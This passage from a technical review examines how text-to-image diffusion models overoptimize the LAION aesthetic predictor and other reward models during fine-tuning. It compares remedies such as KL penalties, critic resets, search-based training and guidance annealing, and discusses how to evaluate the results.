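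ImageReward could place the turning point too late or too early. If ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor both favour detailed, glossy pictures, ImageReward would keep rising for a while after people had lost interest, and the real turning point would come before epoch 100. If ImageReward gives low scores to an unusual style that people would enjoy, the real turning point would come later. Clark and colleagues used PickScore to judge models trained on HPSv2, and called the result only an approximate measure of overoptimization.

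If researchers stop a run when ImageReward starts to fall, ImageReward is no longer independent evidence of quality, because it influenced the choice of checkpoint. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends that studies record which scorers affected training, checkpoint choice and image selection, and then evaluate with a different measure. The survey also cites a search experiment by Ma and colleagues in which choosing images by aesthetic score could lower their CLIPScore, and vice versa, even though no training was involved.

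Recent work still relies mainly on automatic metrics. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) trains on the aesthetic score and PickScore, among other rewards, then uses those two and ImageReward to assess human preference and aesthetic impression. When the aesthetic score is the training reward, the only held-out metrics for these qualities are two other automatic scores, PickScore and ImageReward.

### What people have judged so far

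There is little direct human evidence, and most of it comes from researchers looking at their own images. Clark and colleagues, Uehara and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all describe clear problems at an aesthetic score of about 7. The agreement between separate teams is encouraging, and a problem like every animal having the same background is easy to see without a panel of raters. But the researchers knew which model had made each picture. They also reported obvious failures, so their descriptions can't show when people would first have preferred an earlier checkpoint.

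The best controlled evidence is the MIRA experiment, in which people preferred the images with the lower aesthetic scores in about four of every five comparisons. It shows that people and the predictor can disagree strongly after the score has been optimized. It doesn't show how quickly that disagreement develops, because participants saw only finished images, and neither method fine-tuned the generator.

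In other studies, people compared finished models trained on a different reward. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) used ImageReward, and people preferred its model to those from several earlier methods. The paper observes that DRaFT and ReFL often produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and it interprets the preference result as a sign that its own method resists this. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't show when the losing model went wrong, and a checkpoint from halfway through that model's training might have won.

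To find the turning point, a study would have to show people images from many checkpoints of one run, in random order and without the scores. The rating form in *PAST*, which also fine-tunes on the aesthetic score, would suit such a study because it has separate 1-to-10 sliders for structure, aesthetic appeal, fine detail and two kinds of match with the prompt. Separate ratings would help because variety, beauty and prompt fidelity may decline at different times. Variety would need its own question, with several images shown at once.

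Such a study wouldn't have to be large. If people compared each of ten checkpoints with the base model, using five pairs of images for each of the 45 animals, they would make 225 comparisons per checkpoint. That is enough to estimate the share of wins to within about 7 percentage points. The total would be 2,250 comparisons, or fewer than 25 for each of 100 participants. It would be worth repeating the study with at least a few different training seeds, because runs with different seeds can decline at very different times.

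## What slows the hacking, and what does it cost in score?

The best measured results on the aesthetic score come from DAV, which alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures and training on them. With a KL penalty, it scored 6.99, about one point lower than without the penalty but still slightly above DDPO, and its pictures scored higher on ImageReward than the base model's. Dropout in the predictor did not prevent collapse, and a reward for dissimilar pictures increased variety but lowered the score. KL penalties slow the hacking, but in some experiments the pictures were just as bad as those trained without a penalty once they reached the same score.

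Any remedy that slows training looks good after a fixed number of epochs, because the slower run hasn't raised the score as far. A fairer test compares models that have reached the same score. If their images are equally damaged, the remedy did no more than stopping earlier would have.

### Dropout leaves the target where it was

In the DRaFT experiments of Clark and colleagues, the pictures collapsed even when the aesthetic predictor had a dropout rate of 0.95.

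The paper doesn't specify which layers had the dropout. The released predictor has dropout steps between its linear layers, so that is the likely place. Standard dropout at rate p zeroes each value with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p, which keeps every value's average the same. If D(h) stands for the values h after dropout, two layers give

average of [W₂ D(W₁e + b₁) + b₂] = W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂,

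because only fixed multiplications and additions follow the dropout. Each later layer draws its own random zeros, so the same step works for all five. The average score over all the random versions of the predictor is therefore the ordinary score, w · e + b.

The invented two-number predictor has weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of 5, so an image with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 5 = 7.0. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 sets each number in the embedding to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The score is then 9.0 if both numbers are kept, 7.4 if only the first is, 6.6 if only the second is and 5.0 if neither is. These four cases are equally likely, so the average score is 7.0, the same as without dropout.

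At a rate of 0.95, dropout multiplies each surviving value by 20, so a single gradient can be far off. But over many updates, the errors largely cancel. If the dropout was inside CLIP instead, this calculation wouldn't hold, though the average would still be one fixed reward.

### Paying for dissimilar pictures

Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for making the pictures in a batch differ. A batch of B pictures contains B(B − 1)/2 pairs. To save computation, they matched the batch with its reverse, which gives only B/2 pairs. In a batch of four, this compares the first picture with the fourth and the second with the third. Since the prompts and starting noise are random, averaging over these two pairs estimates the same expected difference as averaging over all six, but less precisely.

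Measuring the difference between two pictures by Euclidean distance or with LPIPS did not work well enough. A run with a large weight on LPIPS produced a lower aesthetic score and overly stylized pictures.

Rewarding the average distance between pictures may help explain the stylized pictures, because it can favour a few extreme looks over an even spread. Suppose pictures differed only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random pictures would be 1/3 apart on average if the model spread them evenly over the scale, but 1/2 apart if it made half of them black and half white.

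Optimizing the aesthetic score still pushes every picture toward the same target, so the weight on the diversity term only sets the trade-off between score and diversity.

### A target the model can reach

DDPO keeps pushing as long as some pictures outscore others. *PRDP*, whose experiments with penalty weights came up earlier, gives the model a finite goal. It uses the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, in which the score difference between two pictures determines how far their relative probability should move from the base model's. For pictures a and b made from the same prompt, taking logarithms gives

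β [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))] = s(a) − s(b).

The method computes the left side from the probabilities of the denoising steps. It then trains the network to minimize the squared difference between the two sides.

At β = 10, for example, a picture scoring 7.5 should become only 5% more likely, relative to one scoring 7.0, than it was in the base model. Once it has, the error for this pair is zero and the pair no longer changes the weights.

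*PRDP* compared the method with DDPO over 250 epochs of training on the aesthetic score. With a weak penalty, the method still overoptimized.

A finite goal protects a training run that goes on too long, but it doesn't make the predictor better at distinguishing good pictures from bad ones. In theory, raising β lowers the score at which training settles, so choosing β takes much the same judgment as choosing a checkpoint.

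### Resetting part of a critic

TDPO, Zhang and colleagues' variant of DDPO, adds a critic, which is a small network that predicts the final score from an unfinished picture. DDPO gives every denoising step the same credit, but TDPO credits a step with the final score minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 6.3 for a half-finished picture of a wolf that ends up scoring 6.5, the next step gets a credit of 0.2. The critic reuses the LAION predictor's CLIP encoder, and its five layers are the same sizes as the predictor's. TDPO updates the generator 100 times per epoch, once for each denoising step in each half of the data.

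The researchers noticed that a slowly growing share of the critic's neurons became dormant, meaning that their average output was zero. They then tried resetting different groups of neurons to fresh random weights at regular intervals:

- Resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimization worse.
- Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, but by less.
- Resetting only the active neurons reduced it.

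TDPO-R is TDPO with the active neurons reset every 10 epochs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dormant neurons limit overoptimization, while active neurons contribute to it through "primacy bias", the tendency of a learning system to overfit its earliest experience. The experiments support resetting the active neurons rather than the dormant ones, but they are weaker evidence for this explanation.

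In the cross-reward comparison, which accounts for differences in aesthetic score, both versions of TDPO did better than DDPO and AlignProp. Resetting the active neurons helped more than adding a KL penalty to TDPO. At an aesthetic score of about 7, TDPO's pictures included photographs and paintings, with backgrounds that suited the animals. The advantage also held for eight animals outside the training list. TDPO raised the score faster than DDPO, so these gains didn't come from slower training.

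This is good evidence of a better trade-off, but the pictures all come from one random seed, and other experiments showed that the decline can begin at very different times with different seeds. Also, when Lee and colleagues measured TDPO without the resets, its pictures were less varied than DDPO's at about the same aesthetic score.

The critic also doesn't remove the underlying incentive. Its prediction V(x_t) depends on the picture before the step and not on the step taken. For pictures sampled from the current model, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged:

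average of [V(x_t) · ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)] = V(x_t) · ∇(total probability) = 0,

because the total probability is always 1. TDPO therefore still aims for the highest average score, and its advantage must come from the route that training takes, for example through less noisy updates. This argument is only approximate once the program reuses old pictures or clips the updates, but it suggests that a long enough run could still collapse.

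### Searching first, then training

DAV, by Lee and colleagues, has the model learn from better pictures than it would normally produce. Each round has two stages.

1. **Search.** At every denoising step, the program draws several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner picture. The gradient of the score nudges these candidates in a promising direction. For each one, the program estimates the finished picture and its score, then picks a candidate at random, with better odds for those that promise higher scores.
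2. **Training.** The generator learns to assign high probability to the denoising paths that the search found.

The gradient is optional, so DAV also works with rewards that have none.

DAV's training stage minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. The usual penalty averages over the model's own pictures, so a kind of picture the model no longer makes has little effect on it. DAV averages over the pictures from the search, so the loss becomes very large if the search finds both photographs and paintings but the model gives photographs almost no probability.

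This preserves only the variety that the search finds. Each search starts from the current model, so it will rarely find a look that the model has nearly lost.

Repeated rounds also add up. If a round multiplies each picture's probability by exp(s/α), where α sets how strongly the search prefers high scores, and the generator learns the result perfectly, then after k rounds the distribution is proportional to

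p₀(x) · exp(k · s(x)/α).

This ignores the discount the method applies to early denoising steps. In the earlier example, where 10% of images are paintings and paintings score one point higher, α = 1 would raise their share to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 94% after five. Unless something limits this shift, DAV would therefore also end up producing images with a single look.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this reading. When they kept using the original model's search target instead of updating it each round, the aesthetic score did not rise. The repeated updates evidently matter for the gain, but they also risk over-optimizing the score.

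A second version, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. The search can also run after training to improve each picture as the model makes it.

| Version, after 100 epochs | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV, search left on | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL, search left on | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

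The base model's ImageReward was 0.90 and its LPIPS-A was 0.65. DAV-KL scored slightly higher than DDPO on aesthetics and far higher on ImageReward, where DDPO averaged 0.27. This is a better trade-off, because stopping DAV-KL earlier would not explain a higher ImageReward at the same aesthetic score. The penalty also made ImageReward more consistent across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.21 without the penalty.

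It is harder to tell from the first two rows whether the penalty itself improves on plain DAV, because DAV-KL's pictures are better by these measures but have a lower aesthetic score. With the search left on, DAV-KL beats plain DAV in every column, but this takes more computing time because the program must search for every new picture.

Variety fell in all four versions. Plain DAV lost 0.12 of LPIPS-A, about 70% of what DDPO had lost by its chosen checkpoint, and reached a much higher score. Lee and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the computation its search requires. They also note that the method estimates the finished picture poorly when the picture is still mostly noise.

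### Turning the fine-tuning down

Three simpler remedies require no change to the search or the critic. Clark and colleagues compared them in a larger DRaFT experiment that used HPSv2 for training and PickScore for evaluation. The experiment did not use the aesthetic predictor.

The three methods meant to slow the hacking were early stopping, a KL penalty, and LoRA scaling, which multiplies the added weights by a number s below 1 after training.

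LoRA scaling kept PickScore highest for a given gain in HPSv2. It also lets a user try many values of s on one finished model, while each strength of KL penalty needs its own training run.

The result is weaker evidence of how people would judge the pictures, because HPSv2 and PickScore are so closely related. The test may also have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because Clark and colleagues computed it from the noise prediction at the last denoising step only. The penalty therefore didn't directly constrain the network at the earlier steps, where the composition takes shape.

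When Jena and colleagues measured variety instead, LoRA scaling tended to do better than a KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty did better for models trained on HPSv2. The earlier ranking may therefore not hold for the aesthetic predictor.

They also explain why scaling the weights can act like a penalty. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and θ* the fine-tuned ones. Near θ*, they approximate the training loss by a bowl whose curvature is described by a matrix H. Adding a penalty of strength a, shaped by the same matrix, gives

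(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) + a(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀).

The minimum is at θ₀ + (θ* − θ₀)/(1 + a), the base model plus a scaled-down version of the change. Clark and colleagues used a scale of 0.75, which corresponds to a = 1/3, to reduce overfitting in their three-reward model.

The derivation assumes that the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped all the way back to the base model. A collapsed model is far from the base model and may still be gaining reward, so the formula is more useful for intuition than for predicting what a half-strength model will generate.

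### Base model first, fine-tuned model last

LoRA scaling weakens the fine-tuning equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because the early steps decide what kind of picture will emerge and the later ones fill in detail. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), uses the base model early and hands over to the fine-tuned model gradually. At step t the sampler follows

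γ(t) · base prediction + (1 − γ(t)) · fine-tuned prediction,

where γ falls from 1 at the start, when the picture is pure noise, to 0 at the end. The base model's random variation can then settle the pose and background before the fine-tuned model adds its style. AIG needs no retraining, and users can adjust the schedule. It does need predictions from both models wherever it mixes them, which adds computation to each picture.

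The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each fine-tuned with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2. The researchers compared AIG with LoRA scaling and with eight strengths of KL penalty. Each strength took 32 GPU hours, or 256 for all eight on one model and one reward. AIG kept more variety than the other two methods at a given reward with PickScore, but its advantage was smaller with HPSv2.

Some of the variety measures count any change from the base model's style as a loss of variety. To avoid this, Jena and colleagues also compared how widely the images spread along their main directions of variation, ignoring where the centre of that spread lies. By that measure, a model that replaced varied photographs with equally varied paintings would lose no variety.

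In a user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes between AIG and ordinary DRaFT. For each vote, they saw nine pictures from each method for the same prompt, so they could judge variety as well as individual quality. They preferred AIG for both, and its pictures still matched the prompts. Giving every participant equal weight did not change the results much.

It is easy to produce more varied images than DRaFT, since any step back toward the base model should make a collapsed generator's images more varied. The preference for AIG's quality is more informative, because it suggests that fine-tuning had gone further than people wanted. But the study didn't include LoRA scaling or the base model, so it can't show that people would prefer AIG to either.

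AIG depends on there being a high-reward version near every kind of picture the base model makes. This is plausible when the pictures mainly need a change of style, which is most of what the aesthetic score changes, but less so when they show the wrong number of animals. With the LAION predictor, AIG might preserve different poses and backgrounds while the later steps still give every picture the same style, but these experiments did not test that predictor.

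### Penalizing only suspicious scores

An ordinary KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to pictures whose reward looks untrustworthy. They call a picture's reward uncertain if the training reward ranks it much higher than other reward models do:

U(x) = w(training reward) − average of w(other rewards),

where w is the share of the batch that the picture beats. If a picture beats 95% of its batch on the training reward, but only 40% on one check and 50% on the other, U is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The method penalizes roughly the most uncertain 10% of pictures, which He and colleagues report is enough to prevent reward hacking.

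The experiments use the LAION predictor and ImageReward as checks, so they don't show what happens when the aesthetic score is itself the reward. The predictor couldn't then serve as a check on its own score, and another model would have to replace it. The gate also misses any fault that the models share. If they all score glossy pictures too high, their scores will agree and U will stay low.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, because a fixed reference increasingly holds back improvement. It gives extra credit to high-quality pictures that differ from the rest, but this bonus cannot turn a bad result into a good one.

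Replacing the reference weakens the penalty over time, for the same reason that DAV's rounds add up. In the ideal case, with every picture penalized, ten replacements at β = 1 would allow as much change as one run at β = 0.1. GARDO therefore relies on the gate and the diversity bonus to prevent collapse.

He and colleagues illustrate the method on an artificial distribution with several high-reward clusters. DDPO with a strong KL penalty failed to raise the reward, and with a weak one it lost most of the clusters. The diversity bonus alone recovered them, including one that the starting model rarely produced, and the full method also reached the highest reward. This suggests that the bonus can change the trade-off, but a small artificial problem provides little evidence of how well the gate detects bad pictures.

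### Does a KL penalty only buy time?

Liang, Zhang and Yang found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) that a KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward. But when runs with and without the penalty reached comparable rewards, their pictures showed similar hacking. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays the hacking. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. Rewards with a checkable answer, such as whether the requested objects are present, often led to missing or simplified backgrounds.

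The observation is qualitative, and the paper's experiments don't use the aesthetic predictor. But it agrees with the earlier idealized account, in which training longer without a penalty has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Two ideal runs with the same average score would therefore produce the same model, even if only one of them had a penalty.

Real runs can depart from this ideal, and a penalty can then help. In the aesthetic experiment by Uehara and colleagues, the models trained with and without a penalty reached almost equal scores, but the unpenalized model moved much further from the base model and made worse pictures. Here the penalty improved the trade-off as well as slowing the run.

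The two findings are compatible. A penalty helps if it prevents unnecessary changes, but it can't prevent the changes that raise a faulty score most efficiently. If the predictor gives its highest scores to one style, the model will favour that style as its average score rises, even with a perfectly applied penalty.

Liang and colleagues had more success with training on several rewards at once. When they used the GenEval benchmark to reward the generator only for drawing the correct objects, it often left out the background. Adding a human-preference reward kept the objects and produced richer scenes.

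The cost shows in their runs on three rewards: GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP's match with the prompt.

| Generator and reward | Base model | Trained on that reward alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |

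The combined runs probably fall short partly because they trained less on each reward. Every run lasted 300 iterations, and the combined runs divided their prompts equally among the three rewards. The GenEval shortfall is modest on the newer generator and much larger on the older one.

For the aesthetic score, a second reward that depends on the prompt could penalize a missing animal or a shark on grass. The predictor would still favor one look, and the second reward might favor some of the same features. Liang and colleagues found that combining rewards reduced the hacking and delayed its onset, but shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training. They still recommend early stopping.

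## Can the predictor judge models trained on other rewards?

The predictor can only partly judge models trained on other rewards. If researchers train a generator to draw legible text or the right number of objects, a falling aesthetic score is a useful warning that the pictures have got worse. A rising score is weaker evidence that they have improved, especially after training on PickScore or HPSv2, because those reward models give high scores to many of the same looks. The predictor is also poor at detecting deformed objects. In a test on 202 pairs of images, it gave the higher score to the image without visible faults only 42% of the time.

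### Left out of training, but not independent

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 train on other rewards and report the LAION score as a held-out check. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore in one experiment. To detect reward hacking, it reports the LAION score and other automatic metrics on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) trains on five rewards, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, and lists the aesthetic score as "out-of-domain". *RubricRL* (2025) rewards images for meeting a list of written criteria and describes the LAION score as independent of those rewards.

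He and colleagues also list the aesthetic score among their "unseen" metrics, but their method, GARDO, uses it during training to select which pictures to penalize. GARDO tends to penalize pictures with low aesthetic scores, which helps keep the average score up.

Leaving the predictor out of training entirely doesn't make it independent either. Suppose that

training reward = q + s + u,
aesthetic score = q + s + v.

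Here q is what people value in a picture, s is a bias the two models share, and u and v are each model's own errors. If q, s and u are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, selecting pictures whose reward is 3 points higher raises each of the three by 1 point on average. The aesthetic score rises by 2 points, but only half of that increase comes from quality. Under stronger optimization, q may start to fall, and the aesthetic score will keep rising as long as s grows faster than q falls.

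### Where the shared taste comes from

The LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP, according to the survey of reward models in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). They use different versions of CLIP, so their weaknesses may differ, but any weakness shared by those versions could affect all three.

The human ratings also overlap, because according to the same survey, HPSv2's annotators prioritised image quality over matching the prompt. Much of what HPSv2 learned must therefore concern how a picture looks, which is all the LAION predictor can score. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes a bias toward oversaturated colours to CLIP-based rewards, including PickScore and HPS.

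Developers also tend to discard unusual opinions. The LAION predictor learned from average ratings, and HPSv3 only from pairs on which its annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images can reach 10 to 15.

RubricRL's results suggest that HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score partly overlap, so training on HPSv2 is a good way to raise the LAION score but not always the best one. With Qwen-Image as the generator, RubricRL's method raised the LAION score from 5.33 to 5.68 and came second, apparently to a model trained on HPSv2. With a generator based on Phi-3, it reached 5.36 and beat the model trained on HPSv2.

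### Janus-Pro learns brighter colours

Hong and colleagues tracked the aesthetic score throughout training. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece instead of by diffusion, in four ways:

- on HPSv2 alone
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
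- on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPSv2 raised both the HPSv2 score and the aesthetic score, but measures of compositional correctness and match with the prompt clearly fell. The pictures developed vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 steps for this run, because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

Training on the detector or on ORM instead raised the training rewards but lowered the aesthetic score, and the pictures became simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

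Someone using only the aesthetic score would therefore pick the HPSv2 model, which had lost accuracy, over the detector and ORM models, which had become better at showing what the prompt asked for. But those models had also lost realism and variety, so neither choice is clearly right.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the finished models on WISE, a separate benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. The results for the HPSv2 run were mixed.

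| Model | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| The same, trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| The same, trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

The smaller model improved in aesthetics, realism and consistency. The larger one improved in aesthetics but got worse in realism and slightly worse in consistency. The smaller model's pictures may have been so poor at the start that almost any polish helped. Since realism can fall while aesthetics improve, an aesthetic score can't replace a measure of realism.

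### The pictures with extra limbs

All four kinds of training produced structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models give images with such artifacts lower scores, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 human-annotated image pairs. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

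| Model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

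The DeQA and MANIQA models rate image quality without using the prompt. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that rates both image quality and how well the image matches the prompt.

The LAION predictor did worse than chance, and random guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the faulty images tended to have richer colours or more detail, which would have raised their scores, but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

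The test shows that a high aesthetic score doesn't guarantee that objects are intact. It doesn't show that the predictor disagrees with people about which image is more attractive, because the annotations recorded artifacts, and a striking picture of a three-legged cyclist may still please someone at first glance.

HPSv2 was no better than guessing, within the margin of error. Training on HPSv2 and judging by the LAION score therefore provides almost no protection against structural damage at either stage. ImageReward is a better choice for detecting such damage, although it still scored the faulty image higher in 62 pairs. The test did not include PickScore.

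ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. They used about 200 example images to automatically refine the question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers about artifacts. Its 80% result warrants more caution than the others because the same team built the method and the test. Adding ArtifactReward to the HPSv2 reward raised the 7B model's realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered its aesthetics from 0.653 to 0.582. A model's aesthetic rating can therefore fall even when its images really improve.

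### A looser leash and a higher score

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The paper's method, CRD, compares the rewards of pictures made for the same prompt and penalizes movement away from the base model. The Flow-GRPO models below were trained on PickScore alone, while the DiffusionNFT and CRD models were trained on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore together.

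| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP match with the prompt (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.39 | 0.87 | 27.99 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 6.15 | 1.24 | Not reported |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL penalty | 5.92 | 1.28 | 27.81 |
| DiffusionNFT | 6.04 | 1.46 | 28.80 |
| CRD | 5.70 | 1.35 | 29.63 |
| CRD, guidance of 3 when sampling | 5.47 | 1.36 | 30.01 |

The model trained without the penalty has the highest aesthetic score. *Flow-GRPO*, the original source of those two rows, reports that this model's pictures converged on one style and that different seeds gave nearly identical results, while the model trained with the penalty kept its variety. Ranking the two by aesthetic score would therefore put the collapsed model first.

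The LAION score is the only held-out metric in *Flow-GRPO* that favours the collapsed model. The model with the penalty scores higher on DeQA (4.22 against 4.16), ImageReward (1.28 against 1.24) and UnifiedReward (3.66 against 3.57). These margins are small, so they are weak evidence that the model with the penalty makes better individual pictures, and none of the metrics measures variety.

The paper suggests that its metrics missed the damage because they overlap with PickScore. That is plausible, but even a completely independent metric would have missed the damage if it scored one picture at a time.

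The CRD rows show a similar trade-off without further training. Stronger guidance at sampling time improved the match with the prompt but lowered the aesthetic score, while ImageReward barely changed. Choosing by aesthetic score would favour weaker guidance, even though the images follow the prompt less closely.

People did not rate the models in this table. The closest human evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, whose 12 expert evaluators compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 prompts per reward. They judged aesthetics separately from quality, which covered structural coherence and freedom from artifacts. Training with Flow-GRPO on PickScore made image quality worse than the base model's. Mao and colleagues' method keeps retraining PickScore to tell generated pictures from good reference images. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of its pictures to the base model's in 72.6% of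 comparisons, but the pictures still lost some quality.

So a gain in aesthetics after PickScore training can be genuine, and people may see it too. But the same pictures may also have lost quality, and the artifact test suggests that the LAION predictor is badly suited to detecting such a loss.

### When the reward has nothing to do with beauty

The aesthetic score is more useful when the training reward measures something else. In *Flow-GRPO*, training without a KL penalty lowered the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 4.93 when the reward was GenEval, which checks for the correct objects, and to 5.13 when the reward was text accuracy. With the penalty, the scores fell only to 5.25 and 5.32, respectively. ImageReward also fell in both runs without the penalty, but rose in both runs with it.

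He et al. saw the same pattern when they trained the same generator on text accuracy. Without a penalty, the aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67, and the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for the difference between rewards. They define "manifold drift" as fine-tuning that pushes a model's outputs outside the range of images the pretrained model could make. A text-accuracy reward scores only the text in a picture, so drift in the rest is easy to notice. PickScore rates the whole image, so a model can drift while its pictures still look good. An aesthetic metric would then be most likely to detect drift where a person would notice it anyway, though it can still save that person from checking every checkpoint.

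However, the size of the drop in aesthetic score is a poor guide to the damage. Zhu and colleagues also used a method called AWM to train a model on text accuracy without classifier-free guidance. The aesthetic score fell only from 5.39 to 5.22, but ImageReward fell from 0.87 to −0.64. *DiffusionNFT* reports a similar pattern without any fine-tuning. Switching off guidance in the base model lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.24 and its ImageReward from 0.85 to −0.58, while the aesthetic score fell only from 5.36 to 5.13.

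A drop in score can also be harmless. A plain street sign may score lower than an ornate one and still be what the user wanted. The falling score for four wolves in DDPO's ImageReward run may also have been harmless.

Zhu and colleagues point out that CRD was the only method to improve the aesthetic score while training on GenEval, from 5.39 to 5.44. GenEval has little to do with beauty, so the rise probably didn't come from a taste shared by the reward and the predictor. But if scores vary by about half a point from picture to picture, and each model makes one picture per DrawBench prompt, a gap of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. The result is better evidence that CRD avoided obvious damage than that it made the pictures more beautiful.

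### Reasons to keep reporting it

The predictor uses little enough compute that researchers can score every checkpoint of a run. It doesn't need the prompt, so it complements metrics that mix beauty with prompt fidelity. *ROCM* (2025), a study of reward fine-tuning, reports six automatic metrics, and the predictor is the only one that doesn't use the prompt. The predictor's scores correlate moderately with human ratings on ordinary generated images.

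The LAION predictor also has a fixed formula, so researchers can use it to compare a new generator with one from several years ago, whereas a commercial AI judge may change or disappear. The predictor's weights have been public since 2022, and new papers still use them. *Autoregressive View Model* (2026), for example, scores every frame of its generated sequences with the predictor, following the video benchmark VBench.

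The published scores are less comparable than this suggests. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 5.39 in *Flow-GRPO*, 5.36 in *DiffusionNFT* and 5.07 in the paper by He and colleagues. The largest gap, 0.32, exceeds the difference that the KL penalty made in the PickScore runs. Different prompts, sampling settings or versions of the predictor could explain this gap.

The predictor's versions and scales are easy to confuse. *Flow-OPD* (2026) links its aesthetic metric to LAION's original repository, which holds version 1. Scores from version 1 are not comparable with those from version 2. *Autoregressive View Model* divides the score by ten, so its 0.55 would be 5.5 elsewhere. Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 comes from a different developer.

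Even within one paper, the score can rank generators oddly. *DiffusionNFT* reports 5.60 for the older SDXL and 5.50 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, although the newer model does better on all seven other metrics. SDXL's pictures may well be prettier by some standards, but few people would choose a generator for that alone.

### What to measure alongside it

The most useful comparison is between the fine-tuned model and its own base model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and version of the predictor. This removes most of the differences in setup that make scores hard to compare between papers. Even then, a higher score is weaker evidence of better images if training or the choice of checkpoint was influenced by a reward that favors similar images to the predictor.

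An evaluation of content needs to check both whether the image includes what the prompt requests and whether it leaves out unwanted additions. Ban and colleagues reward their generator separately for each. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that its generator began to insert people the prompt hadn't mentioned and to drift toward an anime style. An inserted person might even raise the aesthetic score, since portraits are among the subjects that the LAION predictor scores highly.

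Measuring variety requires several images per prompt and a metric such as LPIPS, computed across seeds. Detecting artifacts requires a dedicated detector or, better, people who look for them. None of these checks can replace the others. In the PickScore runs of *Flow-GRPO*, for example, a check across seeds would have exposed the collapse in variety that all the image-quality metrics missed.

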